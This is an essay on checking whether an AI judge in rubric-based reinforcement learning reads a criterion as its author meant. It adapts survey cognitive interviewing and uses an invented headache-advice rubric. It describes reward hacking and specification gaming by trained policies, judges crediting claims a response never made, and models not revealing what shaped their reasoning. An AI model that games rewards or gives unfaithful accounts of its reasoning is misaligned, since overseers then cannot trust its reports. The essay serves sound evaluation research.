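# Checking whether an AI judge understands a reward criterion as its author intended

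## How a written criterion becomes a reward, and where its meaning can be lost

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by giving each of its responses a number, the reward, and adjusting the model to make high-reward responses more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can calculate the reward by checking a final answer or running tests. Medical advice, essays and research summaries cannot be checked this way, so many developers now write down what a good response should contain and have a second language model decide whether each response contains it.

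That second model is the judge (some papers call it a verifier, a grader or an autorater). Each written requirement is a criterion, and the weighted list of criteria for a task is a rubric. The author is the person or team who wrote the criterion and whose intention counts. The model in training is the policy, and the judge's decision on one response under one criterion is a verdict. The policy usually has no access to the rubric and learns only from the verdicts, so it learns the judge's interpretation of the criterion. If that interpretation differs from what the author meant, training rewards the wrong behaviour, and the policy can drift into specification gaming, which means earning reward by meeting the criterion as the judge scores it but not as the author intended it.

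Survey researchers face a similar problem. Respondents must interpret short written questions without help, and their answers look equally orderly whether or not they understood the questions. To catch misunderstandings before a survey goes out, researchers use cognitive interviewing, in which a few people think aloud, restate the questions and answer follow-up probes. Whether this method also works for a judge model depends on how a criterion becomes a reward and where its meaning can be lost along the way.

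### From the author's wording to a number

Suppose a user writes that they have had a bad headache since the morning and asks what to do. The rubric for this prompt includes the criterion "The response tells the user when to seek emergency care." Its author wants the response to name a specific warning sign, such as a headache that came on suddenly and is the worst the user has ever had, and to tell the user to seek emergency care immediately if they have it. A response that only says "See a doctor if worried" should earn no credit.

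A criterion reaches the judge inside a longer grading prompt that has its own rules. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) print their grading prompt in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The judge receives the user's message, the response and every criterion for that message in a single call, and returns an explanation and a true-or-false verdict for each criterion. Under the prompt's rules, the judge must credit a criterion with several parts only if the response meets all of them, unless the criterion contains "such as", "for example" or "including", in which case one of the listed items is enough. If a criterion's author wrote "gives warning signs, including a stiff neck" and meant the stiff neck to be compulsory, this exception would make it optional, and the author may never have read the prompt that contains it.

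*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for this kind of grading, instead sends each criterion to the judge separately, so that the verdict on one does not affect the verdict on the next, and allows the judge to answer that it cannot assess the criterion. In both arrangements, the judge receives only the criterion's wording from the author. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) passes criterion text to its judges verbatim, even keeping typos like "capitalizatio n" from the scoring guide it borrowed.

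The verdicts then become a reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes the usual method, explicit aggregation: the judge decides each criterion independently, and a weighted sum combines the verdicts. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, positive for something the author wants and negative for something to avoid, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if it does not. In the form that Mahmoud and colleagues use, the reward is

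$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. Give the emergency-care criterion a weight of 5. Add "The response suggests a way to relieve the headache at home" with a weight of 3, and "The response states a diagnosis as certain" with a weight of −2. Now take three responses, none of which states a diagnosis, and compare the reward under the author's reading with the reward from a judge that accepts "see a doctor if worried".

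| Response | Reward as the author intended | Reward if the judge accepts vague advice |
|---|---|---|
| Home remedies, then "see a doctor if worried" | (0 + 3 + 2) / 10 = 0.5 | (5 + 3 + 2) / 10 = 1.0 |
| A specific warning sign and "go now", no home remedies | (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Home remedies, a specific warning sign and "go now" | (5 + 3 + 2) / 10 = 1.0 | 1.0 |

One wrong verdict changes the reward by that criterion's share of the total weight, which is half in this example. This harms training by changing how the responses rank against each other. Mahmoud and colleagues train with Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt and reinforces those above the group's average. Under the author's reading, the average of these three responses is 0.73, and the vague response is well below it. Under the judge's reading,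 the average is 0.9, and the vague response is above it, tied with the best one. Training then discourages only the response that gives just the life-saving instruction.

The formula varies. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) divides by the positive weights only, subtracts penalties from the numerator and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The vague response should then earn 3/8 but gets 8/8, so the same misreading causes a larger error. The paper also notes that any weighted sum lets a response miss a critical criterion and make up the loss on easier ones. Some systems replace the sum with a nonlinear rule, though *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) still describes linear aggregation as the default. *Rubrics as Rewards* also tests implicit aggregation, in which the judge receives the whole rubric and returns one overall score. This leaves no separate verdict on emergency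 care to examine, so an author who wants to know how the judge understood a criterion has a practical reason to prefer the sum.

### Why survey researchers began testing for meaning

The classic evidence that ordinary questions fail comes from the British survey researcher William Belson. Foddy (1993), in *Checks to ensure that questions work as intended*, recounts that Belson and his colleagues went through more than 2,000 questions by 24 market researchers and picked out examples of the six most frequent kinds of problem question, such as those with qualifying clauses or difficult vocabulary. Converse and Presser (1986), in *The Tools at Hand*, describe the fieldwork, in which four samples of about 50 people each answered a short questionnaire about television. The next day, a specially trained interviewer went back and questioned them intensively about how they had understood each question.

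On average, 29% of respondents understood every part of a question within limits that Belson counted as acceptable. Vinten (1994), in *The Art of Asking Questions*, reports that eight of the 29 questions scored under 16%, including one that none of 59 people understood within those limits. The best question scored 58% in Vinten's account and 50% in Converse and Presser's. One poorly understood question asked whether people who turn on the television in the evening generally keep watching until the end of the evening or watch just one or two programmes. Only a quarter of the interpretations were acceptable. Some people took "you" to include their family, and some took "the end of the evening" to mean their own bedtime.

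These figures overstate how often people misread typical questions, because Belson chose questions that he expected to confuse people, and one misread element was enough to fail his test. Foddy also reports a 1953 study in which Nuckols asked 48 people to put nine poll questions of varying difficulty in their own words. One in six of those versions was partly or completely wrong, which is still a high rate but far below 71%. The error rate had little or no relation to the questions' rated difficulty, so an author cannot find the criteria that need testing just by looking for the hard ones.

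The 29% figure should not be applied to language models. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) mentions a question about the "proportion" of viewing time spent on news, where only one of 246 respondents knew how to work out a proportion. A current model has no such difficulty. Belson's explanation of misreading is more useful here. His leading hypothesis was that respondents who find a question hard change it into an easier one and answer that instead, a substitution that nothing in the reply reveals.

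Judges make errors of a similar form. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the judge used for training credited a criterion but all three stronger judges on a reference panel did not. They had another model describe what had gone wrong in each case. In 32.9% of cases, the criterion had two or more required parts and the judge accepted a response that met only some of them. In another 21.1%, the judge checked whether the response was on the right topic, not whether it made the precise claim. For the headache rubric, a judge making that second error would answer "does the response mention getting medical help?" instead of the author's question. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the panel is itself made of models and the classification describes the form of an error without establishing its cause.

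### Four stages of answering, for a person and for a judge

Survey researchers locate misunderstandings by dividing the work of answering a question into stages. *Background Papers*, written by Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues in the early 1980s to bring psychology into survey research, set out the version that became standard. The respondent has to understand the question (comprehension), recall the relevant facts (retrieval), weigh them if the question calls for it (judgement) and select an answer (response). In their example, a person asked whether they have seen a doctor in the past two weeks can go wrong at any of these stages. Each stage has a rough counterpart in an AI judge.

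| Stage | A person answering about doctor visits | A judge applying the emergency-care criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Takes "the past two weeks" as this calendar week and the last | Takes "emergency care" as any medical care |
| Retrieval | Forgets a visit, or merges two similar ones | Overlooks a warning in a long response, or supplies one that is not there |
| Judgement | Cannot date a visit and wrongly places it inside the period | Decides that "if it gets worse" is a specific enough sign |
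| Response | Leaves out a visit from embarrassment | Has the right conclusion but records the wrong label |

The case in the last row is plausible. For a penalty criterion, "met" means that the response did the undesirable thing, so a good response must receive "false". Mahmoud and colleagues' grading prompt gives several worked examples to stop judges from marking good responses "true" on these criteria.

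The stages are a way of sorting errors and should not be read as a description of how an answer is produced. Tourangeau and colleagues acknowledge that even people don't always follow the order. A respondent may, for example, settle on an answer before the interviewer has finished speaking. There is even less reason to assume that a language model goes through four separate steps.

The analogy also fails in ways that affect how to test a judge. Much survey research concerns forgotten events and misremembered dates, and almost none of it applies to a judge, which has no autobiographical memory and has the whole response in front of it. The lack of memory also undermines Belson's method. His interviewer could return the next day and ask people what they had understood, but a judge in a fresh session has no memory of the earlier scoring. If asked to explain an old verdict, it produces a new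 interpretation, which may not match the one behind the verdict.

A tester can run the same prompt on an AI judge a hundred times, or change one word and run it again, without boredom or memory of earlier answers affecting the results. Survey researchers can't do this with human respondents.

Running one judge a hundred times measures how consistent that judge is, not how many readers would share its interpretation. For training this hardly matters, since the reward depends on one judge's reading and there is no wider population to estimate. It matters a good deal when a tester uses other models as a check, because they may share the judge's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The weak one gave about seven times as many incorrect credits, yet the mix of error types was nearly identical. They take this as a sign of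 limits in rubric judging itself, but both judges come from OpenAI, which may explain part of the similarity. Their panel used models from three companies, and each member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95 to 97% of criteria. Against medical and scientific experts, the same models scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement on which 100 is perfect. The two comparisons use different data and measures, and experts also disagree with one another, so the gap does not prove that the models share their mistakes. It is still a good reason not to treat agreement among three judges as three independent confirmations.

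### Four faults behind one wrong verdict

When the judge credits a response that the author would have rejected, the verdict alone does not show why. Four causes are possible, and each needs a different fix.

The author may not have decided exactly what the criterion covers. Suppose the response ends, "If it hasn't eased by tonight, ring an out-of-hours doctor." That is specific about time, vague about symptoms and short of emergency care, and the author may never have considered whether it counts. Rewording the criterion will not help until the author decides. Kalton and Schuman say that writing a factual question must begin with a precise definition of the fact, and they show that even the number of rooms in a home is hard to define (does a kitchen count if the household only cooks in it?). A colleague might leave such a question open, but a judge has to pick one meaning in order to score.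 *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes this point about an OpenAI rubric for political bias, whose key terms include "legitimate viewpoints" and "valid justification", which political traditions understand differently.

The wording of a criterion can also omit part of a clear intention. "Go to the emergency department if you are worried" tells the user when to seek emergency care, so it satisfies every word of the criterion, but it lacks the warning sign that the author wanted. A judge that credits it has read the criterion correctly. Bradburn and Danis, in their contribution to *Background Papers*, make much the same distinction for surveys, between failing to specify what a concept covers (which income belongs in "family income") and using a concept that is itself imprecise ("liberalism"). The obvious way to fix an omission is to write a longer criterion, but readers may ignore the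 added detail. Kalton and Schuman cite a check on the 1966 sample census of England and Wales in which one householder in six had misreported the number of rooms. The checkers thought this was mainly because people ignored the detailed official definition and used their own.

A third possibility is that the wording is adequate but the judge misreads it. A judge that credits "see a doctor if worried" as advice to seek emergency care has made this mistake, since a doctor's appointment is not emergency care in any ordinary sense. In extreme cases, the wording may barely affect the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics by physicians, and reversed the meaning of the criteria while keeping the responses fixed. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of pairs for responses by one model and 32.2% for another. These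 figures probably overstate the problem, partly because a small model wrote the reversals and the paper reports only a qualitative manual check of them. Some verdicts also should not change. A response that never mentions emergency care fails both "tells the user to seek it" and "tells the user not to", so the judge is right to reject it both times. Even with a generous allowance for such cases, many verdicts that should have changed did not.

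Finally, the judge may read the criterion correctly and misapply it. In its written explanation, the rationale, it might state that the response must name a warning sign and send the user to hospital at once. It might then credit a response that lists the signs of meningitis and recommends rest, having filled in the missing instruction from context. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 17.9% of the incorrect credits in their study were for a claim the response never stated. In their largest category, the response met only part of the criterion, and these errors are harder to classify. The grading prompt explicitly told the judges to require every part, which suggests misapplication. But a judge that misread the criterion's two parts as one requirement phrased twice would give the same verdict.

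Mahmoud and colleagues use a coarser division between verifier failure and limitations in the rubric's design. Verifier failure occurs when the training judge credits what the reference panel rejects, and it includes both misreading and misapplication. Comparing the judge with a panel cannot reveal an unsettled intention or an omission in the wording, because the panel members work from the same flawed sentence and may all credit the same unwanted response. A stronger judge can even make an omission harder to notice, because it applies the written words more faithfully, and only the author can supply what they leave out.

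Survey researchers use the interview to tell the four apart. In a recent example, *The Serendiptionnaire* (2026), respondents thought aloud as they filled in a questionnaire about experiences of serendipity, and the interviewer probed further where their spontaneous remarks did not explain an answer. No published study appears to have put a judge model through the whole procedure, which includes thinking aloud, restatement, probing, revising the criterion and testing again. Rao and Callison-Burch note more broadly that researchers have not yet systematically applied methods from educational measurement and psychometrics to model judges. The existing evidence comes from experiments on single parts of the procedure, most of them designed for other purposes.

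## Writing down what the author means before testing the judge

Thinking aloud, restating and probing all compare the judge's reading of a criterion with the author's, so the author has to write that reading down. Belson could count an answer as a misunderstanding only because he had limits to compare it with. An author who writes one sentence and keeps the rest in mind has no such limits. When that author reads a verdict with a fluent rationale, they can decide that it is or isn't roughly what they meant, but they have no written account to check that decision against.

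A written record of what the author meant is more reliable than memory, because people's intentions change while they grade. This is usually called criteria drift, a name given by Shankar and colleagues (2024) in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that turns a user's criteria into automatic checks. GPT-3.5 had extracted up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets, and the participants had up to 40 minutes to grade its outputs and settle on a set of checks while thinking aloud. Five of the nine wanted new criteria once they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For instance, two participants began by requiring that every extracted name be a proper noun, then relaxed this to "most" when they saw how much the outputs varied. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they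 had to start grading to find out what their criteria were.

Participants in the study also meant different things by the same criterion. Everyone wanted no hashtags in the output, but one participant meant that a name appearing as #Nike should not be extracted at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both of them the same check, a search for the # character, which matched the second participant's grades but not the first's.

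A single short session with nine people can't show how common drift is. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would end it, since participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them and new outputs keep arriving. Two years later, in *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) saw much the same. Their 12 participants, who had experience with LLM evaluators, discovered their criteria piecemeal as they looked at scored records. Their tool, Attune, lets users mark the correct score on records as they go and tracks its agreement with those scores. *RubricCraft* (2026) uses differences among attempts at the same task instead of the user's grades. These differences may reveal distinctions an author would overlook, but they can't show which ones the author cares about.

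One EvalGen participant thought the tool should force everyone to look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria. It seems right for the author to read a batch of real responses first, then write down what they intend, and only then test the judge. If the author's view changes later, they write a new version of the document and relabel the affected cases.

### An intent statement for the emergency-care criterion

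The document is the intent statement. Here is one for "The response tells the user when to seek emergency care."

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Purpose | A user whose headache is dangerous should be able to recognise this from the response and get emergency help at once. |
| Definitions | "Emergency care" means calling an ambulance or going to an emergency department. A "warning sign" is something the user can notice without a test and that separates a dangerous headache from an ordinary one. "When" means with which symptoms, not at what hour. |
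| What counts | At least one correct warning sign, tied to an instruction to seek emergency care immediately. One sign is enough. Wording and position in the response do not matter. |
| What does not count | Advice to see a doctor or pharmacist. Emergency care with no sign ("if you are worried"). Signs with no instruction, such as a list of meningitis symptoms followed by advice to rest. |
| When the text is silent | Ask whether a user who has the sign in the response would go for emergency care at once after reading it. If that is doubtful, give no credit and send the case to the author. |

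The remaining part is a list of borderline cases that the author has already decided, with reasons.

| Response | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "If it hasn't eased by tonight, ring an out-of-hours doctor." | Not met | A deadline is not a warning sign, and this is not emergency care. |
| "With a stiff neck and a fever, get to hospital straight away." | Met | Anyone who follows this will end up in the emergency department. |
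| "A sudden, severe headache can mean a bleed. Seek urgent medical attention." | Not met | A user could take this to mean a same-day appointment. |
| "Call an ambulance now." | Not met | It sends every headache to hospital and doesn't help the user tell which ones are dangerous. |

The purpose describes an effect on the user rather than features of the text, because the author will need to apply it to responses that nobody foresaw. Definitions help with ambiguous terms, and decided cases help with vague ones. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* calls a term ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings and vague if it has one meaning with a blurred edge. "When" is ambiguous because it could refer to an hour or a symptom, and a definition settles which. "Severe" is vague, and some headaches will be borderline however long the definition is. Decided cases handle these better. As with precedents in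 common law, the labeller asks which decided case the new response most resembles.

The rule for silence is needed because judges often decide cases that the text does not settle. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, gave judges pairs of short answers to simple tasks, with each answer better than the other on some criteria. The rubric did not rank the criteria, so it supported no winner. GPT-6.1-sol still named one in 176 of 400 presentations, and in 119 of those it did not state the extra premise it had relied on. Under an explicit rule to withhold a winner whenever criteria conflicted, it named none in 400, although the required output format also changed and may explain part of the difference. Six weaker open-weight models, running without reasoning, broke the rule by picking winners in 9% to 81% of conflicts, even though they were given the correct score on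 each criterion and an explicit ban on majority voting. Whenever one of these models picked the same winner after the two answers swapped places, that answer was ahead on more criteria.

Unlike those gaps, which lie between criteria, the headache rubric's gap lies inside a single criterion. The judge has to fill it too, and until the author decides such cases, nobody can say whether the judge did so correctly.

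The judge does not see the author's statement during testing, because it will see only the criterion during training. A tester who pastes the statement into the prompt is testing a different, longer criterion. The longer one may turn out to be better, but that is a question for when the criterion is rewritten. Some developers already keep similar records. In *APTER* (2026), a framework for training on rubrics built by experts, the experts give each criterion a permanent identifier, a short definition and representative examples, then review the whole set for overlap and unclear boundaries.

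### Faults that are visible before any judge runs

Once the purpose is written down, the author can also check the rubric against it. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) draw on educational measurement to name nine faults to look for, which they call the Rubric Failure Taxonomy (RIFT). Three threaten reliability, so repeated grading may give different results: subjective language, ungrounded verification, and non-atomicity (several requirements in one criterion). The other six threaten content validity, so the rubric may measure the wrong thing: missing criteria, redundancy, rigidity, misalignment, hackability and miscalibrated weighting.

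The emergency-care criterion is hackable, since "go to the emergency department if you are worried" satisfies its wording without naming a sign. It is arguably non-atomic too, because the author wants both a sign and an instruction. But splitting it would be a mistake, because a list of signs with no instruction would then earn half the credit, and the author thinks it deserves none. A taxonomy can help identify suspicious criteria, but checking whether they are actually flawed requires knowing what the author intended.

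Aich and colleagues tested whether the faults leave measurable traces. They took 60 expert-written rubrics for professional work and command-line tasks, and had a model plant one kind of fault at a time, producing 720 damaged versions. They then calculated 17 measurements for each. Among these is the content validity ratio, which Lawshe introduced in 1975. If $n$ of $N$ experts call a criterion essential, then

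$$\mathrm{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

so four votes out of five give 0.6 and two give −0.2. From the changes in these measurements, a simple classifier identified which of eight faults the model had planted 75.0% of the time. A frontier model that read the rubric and named the fault directly managed 56.7%, and it recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound. The contest was uneven, because the classifier worked from the difference between each damaged rubric and its undamaged original, which an author with a faulty rubric does not have. The frontier model's low score is still a warning against asking a chatbot whether a rubric is any good.

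They also found that 10 of 48 expert rubrics put more weight on less essential criteria. But the "experts" who voted on which criteria were essential were personas that GPT-5.5 generated for each task. The finding therefore compares human authors' weights with a model's opinion of what matters, and in any of those ten cases the author may have been right.

### Labelling cases twice, and by two people

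To score a judge, the author needs real responses marked with the right verdicts, as well as the written statement. Working without human labels doesn't seem to help. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a procedure that clarifies rubrics without such labels and found that judges then agreed more with one another but no more with people.

Suppose the author collects 200 responses to 40 questions about headaches, including many near misses. Before anyone labels the responses, the author splits them by question, with 20 questions for development and 20 held out, so that near-copies of an answer don't end up in both sets. Everyone may study the development cases, add them to the list of decided cases and later use them to revise the criterion. The held-out cases are used for none of this, and the judge is scored on them only once, at the end. Without them, an author who adjusts the wording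 until the judge passes can't tell whether the improvement extends to other responses.

The author labels every response without seeing the judge's verdicts, then relabels them all some days later, in a new order and with the first labels hidden. A second expert labels the same responses from the intent statement alone, without talking to the author, and lists any questions they want to ask, since each one marks a gap in the statement.

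Labelling twice is worthwhile because even careful people vary in their judgments. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate research ideas in two rounds, a median of 23 days apart, and hid the same idea in both. On a scale from 0 to 10, the two ratings of that idea had an intraclass correlation of only 0.586, where 1 would be perfect repetition. One person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points to be distinguishable from noise. Yet the weight that the researchers gave to originality, feasibility and the other qualities stayed stable. Zhang and colleagues also tuned an idea-selecting system to the first round of ratings, and its apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for the change in how people rated the repeated idea. A yes-or-no question about emergency care should be easier to answer consistently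 than a request to score a research idea. The length of the gap did not predict the ratings, so the study gives no reason to prefer a particular interval, but a few days should be enough to forget individual responses.

Here is an invented result for the 100 development cases.

| Author's two labels | Responses | Second expert's label |
|---|---|---|
| The same both times | 90 | Agrees on 81, disagrees on 9 |
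| Different | 10 | Matches the earlier label on 5 and the later one on 5 |

Compared with the author's earlier labels, the second expert disagrees on 14 responses, which looks like one real dispute in every seven. Much of it is probably carelessness. Suppose that each person has a settled view of every response and departs from it by accident with probability $e$. The author's two labels differ when exactly one of them is a slip, so $2e(1-e) = 0.10$ and $e$ is about 0.053. A second expert who slipped equally often and shared every one of the author's views would still disagree on 10 responses in 100. Now let $d$ be the share of responses on which their settled views really differ:

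$$0.14 = 0.10\,(1-d) + 0.90\,d, \qquad d = 0.05$$

By this estimate, only about a third of the 14 disagreements come from a difference of opinion. With only 100 responses, the true value could be zero, and the calculation assumes that slips are spread evenly, though people surely make more of them on hard cases. The estimate is still useful for directing attention to the nine responses that the author labeled consistently and the second expert labeled differently. The second expert should label those nine again, mixed in with others, and the two should discuss any remaining disagreements. "Seek urgent medical attention" might be one, if the second expert is a physician who takes "urgent" to mean "now". The author then rules on it and adds it to the decided cases.

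The direction of the author's ten changes of mind also matters. If about half go from "met" to "not met" and half the other way, they are probably noise. If nearly all go one way, the author's standard has drifted and the statement needs a new version. The slip rate also limits how much agreement anyone should expect from a judge, because even one that matched the author's view of every response would differ from a single round of the author's labels about five times in 100.

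### How far experts disagree

Real physicians disagree more than the two in this example. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's response met a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and on 25.8% of those about emergency referrals, the second-highest rate among seven groups of criteria. Little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others, since the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in labels. The criterion's identity accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the particular case.

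Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where a separate group of physicians had tagged the user's message as lacking context or ambiguously phrased. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases tagged as genuine medical uncertainty, about the same as the 13.2% for messages with no uncertainty. A headache user who doesn't mention whether the pain came on suddenly therefore seems more likely to divide physicians than a question medicine can't answer. An author can prepare for this by deciding what a response must do when the deciding fact is missing. For example, under the statement above, a response that only asks "Did it come on suddenly?" earns no credit, because it gives no instruction. Such decisions will help only a little, though, since the tags explain about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

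No physician in the data graded the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate disagreement between physicians from each physician's own inconsistency. They suspect that inconsistency accounts for a large part of the disagreement, and cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with atypia (abnormal-looking cells) repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. The second round of labels from the criterion's author is meant to measure the author's own inconsistency.

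Averaging several experts' judgments does not recover what one author meant. Pan and colleagues used a dataset in which four people compared pairs of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also chose an overall winner. They applied the rule that a response wins if it is better on at least one quality and worse on none. The rule contradicted a rater's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used that rater's own scores, and in 28.8% when it used the average of the other three raters' scores. Because the rule was the same in both cases, the difference came from how the raters interpreted "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless".

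### Conventions that never reach the page

Experts can also agree for reasons that nobody has written down. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* suggests that this may explain why AI judges often score too low. It compared human raters with three LLM judges and Jev, a model that returns probabilities and no text, on seven sets of criteria with graded levels. On six of the seven, all four judges gave lower scores on average than the raters did.

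The gap was widest on essays by school pupils learning English. The raters put 36.3% of scores at levels 4 and 5, while no LLM judge put more than 4.2% there. For grammar, where level 3 is "Some errors in grammar and usage", the judges gave the raters' level at most 19.0% of the time, while the raters matched each other 50.4% of the time. The raters may have learned in training to read "some errors" as some errors for a learner of that age. The judges had only the rubric's wording and a note that level 5 means "native-like facility". On cohesion, whose level descriptions name visible features such as transitional words, the judges came within ten points of the raters.

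Two collections of dialogue used the same wording for a criterion about whether a chatbot's reply is engaging. The judges scored 0.73 to 1.03 levels below the raters in the first collection, but at most 0.31 below in the second. Raters gave the top level in 59.4% of ratings in the first collection and 34.7% in the second. Perhaps they compared each reply with the others around it, which a judge scoring one reply at a time cannot do.

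This is a hypothesis the researchers formed after looking at the errors, and they ran no experiment that varied the text. Other explanations remain possible. The judges may all interpret text too literally, share assumptions from their training data, or be biased against awarding top levels. Disagreement among the raters could alone account for some errors. The hypothesis also doesn't fit the Decider, another model that returns probabilities. It matched the essay labels 51.0% of the time from the same descriptions, about as well as the raters matched each other, and the researchers have no explanation for this.

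One proposal is to give the criterion texts to untrained human readers, which an author can do on a small scale. A second expert from the same profession may share the author's unwritten conventions and so label every case correctly even when the statement is incomplete. If a careful reader with no medical training mislabels the same cases, the statement depends on something that physicians know and the text omits.

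### When a term has more than one defensible reading

In the cases so far, the criterion's author was entitled to decide what it meant. Nobody is wronged when one physician rules that an out-of-hours doctor is not emergency care. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* discusses words like "harmful" and "unbiased", whose meaning reasonable people persistently disagree about. People normally settle what such words mean by arguing, giving reasons and leaving the result open to challenge. An AI judge's verdict looks like the neutral application of a rule, so people don't notice that it depends on a choice between meanings.

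*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* discusses work by He and colleagues, who had a panel of judge models apply Anthropic's constitutional principles and found that the judges often disagreed. He and colleagues treat this as inconsistency and propose tightening the rules until it goes away. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* argues instead that the disagreement reflects a real plurality of moral positions, and that unanimous judges would be more worrying because they would hide it. This gives the judges too much credit, because they also disagree when some of them misread the principles. Disagreement between people is better evidence that a term is contested, provided it persists after they have read the same statement of intent and discussed the cases.

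The paper accepts that many uses require a single reading, and a reward has to be a number. In the criterion "The response treats the user's political opinion fairly," fairness could mean giving each side equal space or giving space in proportion to the evidence. An author who picks one reading trains that view into the model. The author can instead write a criterion for each reading and give each half the weight, so that a response satisfying both earns full credit. Splitting the weight is also a value judgement, but it is visible in the rubric, which fits Pan and colleagues' advice that evaluators declare any premise they add.

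Splitting fails when the readings exclude each other. A response that satisfies either reading then earns half the credit, so the two criteria can't separate responses that fit one reading from those that fit the other. It would be more honest to leave the criterion out of the reward and have people review those responses. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes a similar content-moderation system, in which a model applies several paraphrases of one policy and sends the case back to the policy's writers when the verdicts conflict. People can't review every response during a training run, but an author can try this on the development cases and then split or drop the criterion before training starts.

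## Having the judge think aloud while it scores

A tester can't tell from a judge's verdicts alone whether the judge misread a criterion or misapplied it. Cognitive interviewers look for the cause of a wrong answer by having people think aloud, and say as little as possible themselves. A judge thinks aloud by writing out its reasoning as it scores a response.

### The dispute over what verbal reports show

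In a concurrent think-aloud, people say what they are thinking while they do a task. In a retrospective one, they do the task in silence and describe their thinking afterwards. Speaking may disturb the task, and describing the thinking later depends on memory.

Psychologists have long disagreed about how much such reports reveal. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their own judgments. In one demonstration, shoppers were asked which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair about four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a judgment usually offer a plausible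 theory of why someone would judge that way.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the value of a report depends on what the researcher asks for and when. People can report what they are attending to, and saying it aloud slows their thinking without changing its course. They cannot report an influence they never noticed. If asked why they did something, they have to work out an answer, which may be wrong. The practical advice is to ask people to say what they are thinking, not to explain it. Even on this more hopeful view, a factor people leave out of their reports may still have affected them.

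Recent evidence fits the claim that thinking aloud mainly slows people down. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025), people who thought aloud took longer and solved 49% of problems, compared with 53% for people who worked in silence. The same problems were hard in both conditions.

### Reasoning before the verdict

A language model generates each piece of its reply from all the text before it, so the judge's reasoning can influence the verdict only if the judge writes the reasoning first. A reason written after the verdict is a retrospective report, even if it comes just one line later.

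In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a hint into a model's reasoning so that it would leave out an item it normally lists, then asked the model why the item was missing. They sorted the replies by whether the model disclosed the hint, made up another reason, or evaded the question. According to the title, the inserted reasoning changed the answers, but the models did not reveal this when asked to explain them.

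A think-aloud should therefore put the reasoning first. This also changes how the judge scores, because it then computes its verdict from text that includes its reasoning, which can help or hurt. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges became less consistent when told to give a verdict with no explanation. But *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found that a judge agreed better with human annotators when it gave the score before the explanation.

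If the judge used in training returns only a verdict, the author should have it score the development cases both with and without thinking aloud. When the two verdicts on a case differ, the rationale is for a verdict that training would not have used. Grading prompts like HealthBench's avoid this problem because they already have the judge give an explanation and then a verdict.

A judge's think-aloud also lacks the signs that tell interviewers a question is unclear, such as hesitation, self-contradiction and complaints. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared think-alouds written by models with those of real learners, and its subtitle describes the models' versions as "overly coherent, verbose, and confident". Those models were imitating students rather than reporting on their own work, but a judge's rationale may well be just as smooth, so its fluency doesn't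 show that the criterion was easy to apply.

### The instruction and the coding

The tester keeps the training prompt unchanged except for an added neutral instruction, such as "Before giving a verdict, write down your thoughts as you compare the response with the criterion. Copy the exact words in the response that your verdict depends on." "Explain whether the response names a specific warning sign" would reveal the author's definition to the judge. "Justify your verdict" would prompt the judge to defend its verdict, the kind of report Ericsson and Simon warned against.

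The quotations make it easier to spot claims that came from the judge rather than the response, one of the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found. A program can check that each quotation appears in the response. If the criterion has two required parts and the judge quotes words for only one, the coder knows to check the other part.

Coding means comparing each rationale with the intent statement, using the same questions every time. Take two invented examples. One response reads, "A stiff neck with a fever can be a sign of meningitis. Rest in a dark room and drink plenty of water." The judge writes:

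> The response has to name a warning sign and send the user to emergency care if they have it. It names "a stiff neck with a fever" and links it to meningitis, so the user will know to go to hospital. The criterion is met.

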